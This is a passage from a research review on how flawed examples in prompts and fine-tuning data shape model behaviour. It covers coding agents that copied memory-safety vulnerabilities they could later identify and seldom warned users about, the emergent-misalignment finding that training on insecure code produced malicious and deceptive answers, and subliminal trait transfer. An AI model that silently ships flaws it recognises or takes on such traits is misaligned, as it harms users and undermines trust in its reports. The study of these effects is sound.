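Several later studies put the flaw inside the code that the model had to complete, which makes it harder to tell what the model inferred. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, took the first part of a correct HumanEval solution and reversed one operator, for example by changing a plus to a minus. The 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model completed 54.9% of the programs correctly from the original beginnings and 3.1% from the altered ones. With no beginning, it solved 9.3%.

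Most of this drop probably comes from the difficulty of completing code that already contains a bug, rather than from what the model infers about the programmer. One altered program, for example, subtracts deposits from a bank balance. A correct completion would have to undo the mistake, which is difficult and sometimes impossible. When another model first rewrote the line most likely to contain the bug, CodeGen's score rose to 24.9%.

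A model can also reproduce a bug that isn't in its prompt. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models code from Java projects, cut off just before a line that had once contained a bug. On average, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, and for GPT-4o it was 83%. The models may have memorised the old code, or the preceding lines may make anyone likely to make the same mistake. So a match between a model's bug and a demonstrator's bug doesn't prove that the model copied it from the prompt.

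Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Comment Traps*. They removed faulty lines from 1,000 Python files and put them back near the gap as a comment, which a computer ignores when it runs the program. The coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor then wrote more faulty code than they did with no comment or with unrelated commented-out code. Cutting off the second half of the faulty lines didn't prevent this, and labelling them "Vulnerable" made little difference. Telling the assistants to ignore the comment reduced the defects by at most 22%. The comment contained a faulty version of the lines the assistants had to write, so this test shows the influence of a bad answer to the same question, not of bad work elsewhere.

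Models seem to perform better when a flaw is contained in the supplied code than when it depends on the surrounding project. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested models on adapting existing code to a new project. Bugs caused by a mismatch with the new project lowered their pass rate by 23% on average, compared with about 10% for self-contained bugs.

The most informative successor to the Codex experiment uses current coding agents, models that can explore a project, edit its files and run programs. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed part of a function from real C and C++ projects, at places where a memory-safety vulnerability had once occurred, and asked agents to write the missing part. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of the task and insecure in the other. For example, the insecure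 version lacked the secure version's check that data would fit into the available memory.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and withstood the known attack in 91% of attempts when the examples of similar code were secure, but in only 42% when they were insecure. Across the five agents, this gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35. Some agents may have remembered the original projects, since 64% of GLM 5.3's reasoning records mentioned recalling the code. However, the insecure examples lowered GLM 5.3's score too.

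In a second test, three agents wrote a new web application in a folder next to up to five finished ones. Compared with having no finished applications nearby, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 points on average, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. The effects were much smaller than in the C and C++ projects, probably because the agents could do the task without consulting the existing code.

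Sun and colleagues then used neighbours whose vulnerabilities belonged to classes that didn't apply to the new application. If the agents had inferred that the team was careless and lowered their own standard, they should still have written less secure code. The effects were small and inconsistent, even though the prompt told the agents to follow the existing style. When the researchers made only one class of vulnerability insecure, the new code mostly acquired vulnerabilities of that class. The agents therefore seem to have copied particular patterns more than they matched a general standard. A small general effect could still have gone unnoticed, because even applicable vulnerabilities made a difference of only a few points.

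This differs from the most natural reading of the Codex result, where the buggy examples solved unrelated problems. The results may differ because Codex had only learned to continue code, while the agents' models had also learned to complete tasks. But Codex may also have copied kinds of bug, as the agents copied kinds of vulnerability. Sorting Codex's errors by type and comparing them with the bugs in each prompt would help show whether it did.

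### Knowing about the flaw and copying it anyway

When existing code lacks a check, an agent could reasonably conclude that another part of the program has already checked the data, and so follow the existing code. But Sun and colleagues made sure that each project contained the information needed to find and fix the vulnerability. When asked whether the insecure code they had just written contained any bugs, three agents named the vulnerability in 70% of cases on average.

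In a separate branch of the same conversations, the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agents said they had followed another piece of code with a similar vulnerability. Explanations given afterward may not describe the real cause, but these are consistent with the difference between the secure and insecure versions of the task. The agents rarely volunteered a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its vulnerable code, Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, and the other three never did.

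Instructions changed how much the existing code influenced the agents. Telling them to follow its structure and style widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to introduce bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every attempt when the similar code was secure, but in only 68% of attempts when it wasn't.

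In the web-application test, the warning reduced both the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit from secure ones, compared with the instruction to follow existing style. It apparently made the agents rely less on all the examples, without helping them separate the good from the bad. Someone whose own examples are weak may be better off asking the agent to review its finished code, since the agents recognised most of the flaws at that stage.

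### Errors in the model's own history

During a long task, a model's earlier answers become part of its prompt and can serve as examples for later ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this effect with simple sums in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The prompt listed five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user named a word and the model had to add the word's number to a running total without reasoning first.

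The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled what share of them were wrong. They scored each turn separately, so that one mistake would not make every later answer count as wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors.

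Sinha and colleagues compare this to a drift towards a personality that makes mistakes, which is the kind of inference the chess models made about players. The models had enough information about the task, since they had the correct procedure in their instructions and a few correct examples. A less interesting explanation is that the wrong totals made it unclear which number to continue from. Injecting errors into an unrelated task earlier in the conversation would distinguish between these explanations.

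Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer weren't affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at the task instead of producing the most likely continuation, or that each turn was more independent because the history left out their earlier reasoning. For models that didn't reason, removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced the problem. Asking them to check their own answers didn't solve it completely.

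### An assistant's style from three examples

It is easier to separate style from competence than to separate carelessness from competence. If weak models playing pirates wrote the examples in a prompt, the prompted model could copy their way of talking without copying their mistakes about films. A more practical use of style examples is to make a base model answer like an assistant without post-training it.

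*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) proposed URIAL, which puts a general instruction and as few as three carefully written examples before every question. The examples stay the same whatever the user asks, so they can't supply the answer and mainly show how a helpful assistant writes. The paper reports that the base models Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B did better with URIAL than the versions trained on instructions, or on instructions and human feedback. It presents this as evidence that such training mostly changes a model's style and draws on knowledge the base model already has.

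Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* On MT-Bench, an established test for chat assistants, URIAL did worse than fine-tuning on instructions, especially with more capable base models. The settings that control how a model picks each word from its probabilities were crucial. Adding more high-quality examples, some chosen by a search, brought the base models closer to the fine-tuned ones. With little training data, examples in the prompt could be a workable alternative to fine-tuning.

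Both papers used good examples, so they show how much style a prompt can convey, but not what happens when the examples come from a weak writer. A short, vague answer to a medical question could reflect a preference for brevity or the limits of the writer's knowledge. If the model treats it as a sign of limited knowledge, it might leave out information it could have given, even in answers to other questions. The writer could avoid this by choosing questions they can answer well, but the examples might then be too easy.

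### From narrow examples to a character

Examples can also be evidence about what kind of person wrote them. In the best-known case, which involves fine-tuning, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws (*Emergent Misalignment*). The resulting model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. Its answers included malicious advice, deception and claims that AI should enslave humans. The broad misbehaviour didn't develop when the training data included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

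The model could be inferring what kind of person wrote the code, which would explain this difference. Someone who silently hands over dangerous code is probably careless or malicious, while a teacher who provides the same code for a class is neither. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the fine-tuning uses a representation of personas that the model already had. In its experiments, however, an educational version of the data did not visibly reduce misalignment. The original model never gave a misaligned answer. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.3% of the time, depending on the run, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational data. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the data don't show that the educational version was worse.

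Prompts can also shift a model's character. Bigelow and colleagues got Llama 3.1 8B to answer like an unpleasant persona after enough examples, but those examples described the persona's attitudes directly. A harder test uses facts that identify a character only in combination. Models fine-tuned on harmless facts of this kind about an unnamed historical figure can adopt that figure's views on other subjects. The post *in context learning alone can induce weird generalisation 2* reports that examples in a prompt can have the same effect without fine-tuning. The effect didn't occur with three other datasets from the original fine-tuning work, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names.

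Examples in a prompt therefore don't always give a model the character that fine-tuning on similar data would. This may be partly because of the number of examples, and partly because other evidence in the prompt and in the model's post-training already favours the character of a helpful assistant. This is mostly reassuring for an honest demonstrator with limited ability, because ordinary mistakes are weak evidence of malice and a model with a strong default character would need a lot of evidence to abandon it.

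### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Fine-tuning can pass on a trait that a reader couldn't find in the examples. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which one model, the teacher, was told to be obsessed with cats and then continued sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it with Qwen2.5 7B.

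If the same numbers appeared in a prompt, the model could learn about the teacher only by using them as evidence. On the Bayesian account, this requires the model to assign the numbers a higher probability if they came from a cat lover than if they came from anyone else. Suppose each sequence favours a cat lover by a factor of 1.01 and the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. The odds are still only about 1 to 370 after 100 sequences, but they reach 21 to 1 after 1,000. A faint signal could therefore have no visible effect in a prompt of ordinary length and still matter in a very long one. But if the model's predictions don't distinguish a cat lover from other authors, the factor is exactly 1 and adding examples won't change the odds.

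Fine-tuning doesn't depend on this kind of inference, because each training step changes the weights directly. The 2026 paper attributes the transfer to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones fixed. If that is right, the transfer depends on how the weights change, so a prompt shouldn't reproduce it. A stronger model would then be less likely to pick up a weak model's hidden traits from examples in its prompt than from fine-tuning on the weak model's answers.

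## Examples and today's post-trained and reasoning models

Most of the evidence on weak examples comes from base models from 2022 to 2024. Post-trained models can often work from an instruction alone, so they have less to gain from weak examples, but errors in the examples can still harm their performance. If a model scores 87.5% with no examples, weak examples can raise its score by at most 12.5 points and could lower it by far more.

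Recent base models still depend on examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the quality and length of worked examples substantially changed the reasoning scores of several base models. Longer solutions in the prompt generally raised scores on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. On harder problems, examples could limit how long a model reasoned, so the developers left them out. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base could still solve some of these problems, but GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse without examples. Examples therefore seem to have become less useful mainly because of post-training, not because models are newer.

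### Gains that come from the format

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested 20 instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. They labelled the options with letters, ordinary numerals or Roman numerals, told the models to respond with only the label, and counted anything else as wrong. Adding three answered questions to the prompt raised the average score of 15 of the 20 models, but the gain was not statistically significant for any kind of label.

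| Option labels | Valid label, no examples | Valid label, three examples | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 51% | 58% | +3.1 points |
| Ordinary numerals | 99% | 99% | −0.2 points |
| Roman numerals | 44% | 56% | +3.3 points |

The models already answered in the right form with ordinary numerals, and the examples made almost no difference. When the labels were Roman numerals, the examples helped a few models greatly. Llama 3.1 70B gave a valid label in 11% of its answers without examples and in 83% with them, and its accuracy rose by 35 points. Examples with wrong answers in the right format would probably have helped it nearly as much. The two Phi-3 models almost never answered with a Roman numeral, even after seeing three examples that did. Lim and Lim used compressed open models, so leading commercial models may follow such instructions better.

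The same thing can happen in mathematics. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that three worked solutions raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 E4B on MATH-500 from 67.7% to 77.9%. But the model often failed to put its final answer in the required box. When a second model extracted the answers, Gemma scored about 91% without any examples, so the missing boxes had lowered its score by more than the examples raised it.

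### Good examples can hurt reasoning models

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it warned that few-shot prompts lowered the model's performance, and it evaluated R1 without them. *From Harm to Help* suggests a reason for the drop. People wrote the usual benchmark examples for earlier models, and their short solutions may be worse than what a reasoning model would write by itself. If so, the examples are weak demonstrations for R1, even if every answer is correct.

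To test this, the researchers replaced the usual examples with long solutions written by R1. For each test question, they picked the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000. Three Qwen3 models and two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output all became less accurate. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses on graduate-level science questions were smaller, at 4% to 8% with three examples. Poor examples therefore can't fully explain DeepSeek's result.

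The paper attributes the losses partly to copying from similar problems. One test problem involved choosing chairs from a row of 16 so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides. The example had involved a rule about neighbouring pairs, and the model wrongly concluded that no two chosen chairs could be adjacent. Another illustration is less convincing. The paper faults a model for concluding that the two sets of alternate digits in an eight-digit number divisible by 22 must each add up to 18, but this is correct if the number uses each of the digits 1 to 8 once.

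The researchers then had models compare the example with the new problem, write down which techniques might carry over, and solve the problem without seeing the example's reasoning. With this method, GPT-4.1 scored 48% on the AIME, up from 34% without examples. The reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 percentage points, less than one of the competition's 30 problems. As in the pirate experiment where a model summarised the style of its examples, a description conveyed something useful without the example's details.

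Some results differ from DeepSeek's. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that a single example gave the best or nearly the best results on the 2024 AIME for most models in the R1 family, and that further examples rarely helped. It reports that the 32-billion-parameter model improved by 467% over the prompt without examples. A gain that large requires a starting score below 18%, so the example may have made up for a prompt that did not bring out the model's ability. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found that solutions written by stronger models made better examples than the standard ones. They occasionally beat a prompt with no examples, as with Qwen2.5-72B on MATH, but usually improved on it little or not at all.

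In tests from 2026, examples mostly lowered scores on reasoning tasks. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in altered versions of the real world, an updated R1 solved every problem without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that three examples lowered scores in mathematics and science but raised them in question answering and summarising for most models. The examples gave answers without working, and *DeepSEA* suggests that this may have led the models to skip their own. If so, the examples were weak even though they contained no errors, because they showed less reasoning than the new problems needed.

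### Answering the wrong question

Zhang, Xu and colleagues observed a more extreme failure in Ministral 3 8B, which solved 87.5% of the MATH-500 test problems without examples but 68.1% with three randomly chosen correct solutions in its prompt. They then chose three correct solutions to problems that were similar to the new one and that the model had solved only some of the time. These problems tended to have longer solutions.

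| Examples in the prompt | Average prompt length | Accuracy | Answered an example's question instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 87.5% | not applicable |
| 3 random | 3,859 tokens | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| 3 similar | 11,112 tokens | 26.5% | 64.3% |
| 1 similar | 3,807 tokens | 68.5% | 14.9% |

Cutting the prompt to its earlier length restored the accuracy, but it also removed two of the three examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of the number of competing questions. With three similar examples, about 87% of the model's errors were answers to one of the examples instead of the test problem. Excluding those errors, 74% of responses were correct, compared with 80% when the examples were random. Most of the collapse in accuracy therefore came from answering an example instead of the test problem, although a long prompt may have made that more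 likely.

A separate experiment better isolates the effect of prompt length. The researchers closely paraphrased each test problem and used the paraphrase's solution as the example, which raised accuracy well above that of a prompt with no examples. As they added more copies of the same example, accuracy rose at first but eventually fell below the level without examples, even though the prompt's content was no less accurate or relevant.

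Short written lessons avoided the problem. When the researchers had a model extract advice from earlier attempts and put three random pieces of it in the prompt, Ministral scored 87.4%, almost the same as without examples. Results with whole solutions varied widely. Across three models tested on five tasks each, random examples raised the average score in seven cases and lowered it in eight.

This kind of failure does not depend on the quality of the examples. A model that answers an example's question instead of the user's will be wrong even if the answer it copies was correct for the example.

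### One demonstration for GPT-6 Astra

The strongest model in any of these tests is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had it control a simulated two-armed robot by choosing target positions based on camera images. Without examples or robot-specific training, it ranked above all 40 publicly listed robot-control models, with an average success rate of 22.5%.

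The test with examples used 34 tasks, each with ten arrangements of the objects. The prompt included one successful demonstration of the same task in a different arrangement, given either as camera images with the positions of the robot's arms or as a prose description.

| Prompt | Successes in 340 trials | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 78 (22.9%) | – | – |
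| Images and arm positions | 61 (17.9%) | 31 | 48 |
| Prose description | 44 (12.9%) | 18 | 52 |

If the demonstrations had made no difference, changes in each direction should have been about equally common. If the trials were independent, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 31 to 48 about 7% of the time, so the loss with images is uncertain. A split of 18 to 52 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

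The demonstrations also helped little on the 15 tasks that Astra had never completed without one. It succeeded in two of 150 trials with images and in none with prose. The prompt already described each task and how the simulator would score it, so Astra could learn little more from a demonstration about what to do. Astra often lacked precision, which one demonstration may not be able to supply. The researchers suggest that Astra may also have copied positions that suited only the demonstration's arrangement, but they did not test this separately from the effects of a longer prompt.

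Astra could sometimes use evidence from its own attempts. When the researchers reversed the coordinate axes without explaining the change, it still completed four of eight trials it had previously solved. In one, it noted that it had confused forward and back, then corrected its movements. The limits stated in its instructions had also changed, which may have given it a clue. At least the model doesn't have to adapt an observation of the current scene, as it would one from a different scene.

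### Errors marked as errors

All the examples in these experiments were correct. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) instead showed models a wrong solution to each example problem, marked "Incorrect", followed by a right one, marked "Correct". In one example, a box holds 4 bags of 20 cookies, and each cookie has 20 calories. The wrong solution finds the calories in one bag and divides by 4, while the right one multiplies the 80 cookies by 20.

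The wrong solutions came from weaker models such as Llama 2 7B, so they resembled the weak demonstrations in earlier experiments. Including them still raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 1.6 points over using only the correct solutions, across seven models and four sets of maths problems. Nearly half of this gain came from two versions of Command R+ on GSM8K. When the task was to correct a wrong solution, the gain was 4.4 points.

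The marked errors also lengthened the prompt, so the researchers compared these prompts with ones of similar length that contained 14 correct examples instead of eight. The prompts with marked errors did better in over 80% of comparisons across all the tasks. Adding GPT-4's explanation of each error made the results slightly worse.

When a prompt marks a wrong answer as wrong, the answer becomes evidence of an author who can recognise mistakes. In the earlier invented case of the careful and careless programmers, three faulty functions in the prompt cut the model's chance of writing a correct one to 41%. Suppose the prompt instead presents the same functions as mistakes and follows each with a correct version. If the two programmers differ as much in correcting code as in writing it, the chance is 89%, the same as after three correct functions.

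Alazraki and colleagues did not test a prompt with the same wrong solutions unmarked, so their results don't measure how much the marking contributed. Marking an error without correcting it may not be enough, since the coding assistants that copied faulty code from a comment did so almost as often when the comment was labeled "Vulnerable".

Zhao and Yu (2026), in *The Value of Being Wrong*, use a model's past mistakes to choose examples for questions about images. They first run the model on a labelled collection and save the items it gets wrong. For a new image, they take the model's initial answer, find past mistakes in which it gave a similar answer, and show it those items with their correct answers and a warning that they are tricky. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

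| Examples in the prompt | Identifying birds | General questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Similar images | 81.2% | 43.2% |
| Similar images and random past mistakes | 81.2% | 42.9% |
| Similar images and relevant past mistakes | 82.6% | 47.8% |

Including random mistakes didn't help, so the benefit depended on warning the model about the error it was likely to make. Most of the gain on birds came from ordinary examples, probably because the model could copy the species name from an example of a bird that looked the same.

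Both methods need someone who knows the right answers, and a weak demonstrator who could reliably mark their own errors would not have made most of them. Some tasks are exceptions. For example, a person who can't solve an equation can still substitute a proposed solution and see that it fails. A literal-minded labeller has no similar way to check whether they have missed sarcasm.

### Instructions that contradict the examples

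A model that no longer needs examples may still be misled by bad ones, since even good examples lowered the scores of models that did well without them. Reasoning first doesn't reliably prevent harm from examples. It kept Qwen3 models from following the errors in their earlier sums, but other Qwen3 models still did worse after reading good solutions. The coding agents of 2026 still copied vulnerabilities that most of them could identify when asked.

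Another possibility is that post-training has made models rely more on instructions and less on examples. This fits the finding that instruction tuning often makes models more resistant to flipped labels. It would also explain why an example adds so little once the prompt describes the task. But examples still matter when the instructions don't state the rule. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, for instance, the instructions specified only what kind of answer to give, such as the name of a sport, so the models had to infer the rule from the examples.

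The two explanations are easier to separate when an instruction and the examples disagree. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, created a small conflict of this kind for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They might tell the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse", then ask it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. Averaged over 870 pairs of words, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%. Adding one ordinary sentence in between, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", made the usual word more likely again. Without the instruction, such sentences had almost no effect.

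Goworek and Dubossarsky also describe a 2026 study by Camassa and Shiller that gave models an instruction and repeated demonstrations contradicting it. After enough demonstrations, models can stop following the instruction and continue the pattern. This is evidence that instructions have not fully replaced demonstrations in determining what models do. Standard capability tests are poor predictors of which models will abandon the instruction.

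An instruction can lose influence even when the prompt contains no examples. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested models on prompts with one instruction from the system's operator and a conflicting one later. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models followed the operator's instruction in 76% to 85% of cases when the instructions stood alone, but in only 46% to 70% when realistic text surrounded them. In such text, models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of the 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

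Post-training therefore seems to have made models follow instructions more closely without making them less responsive to examples. A weak labeller's labels conflict with the instruction less than the examples in these experiments do, because they contradict it only where the labeller is wrong. A model might find these errors easier to ignore, but it might also treat them as clarifying the instruction. In the word experiment, single sentences had little effect until the prompt included an instruction whose meaning they could change. Similarly, if the instruction is to sort reviews by opinion and several sarcastic ones are labelled "positive", a model that follows instructions well might conclude that the user means the opinion as literally stated.
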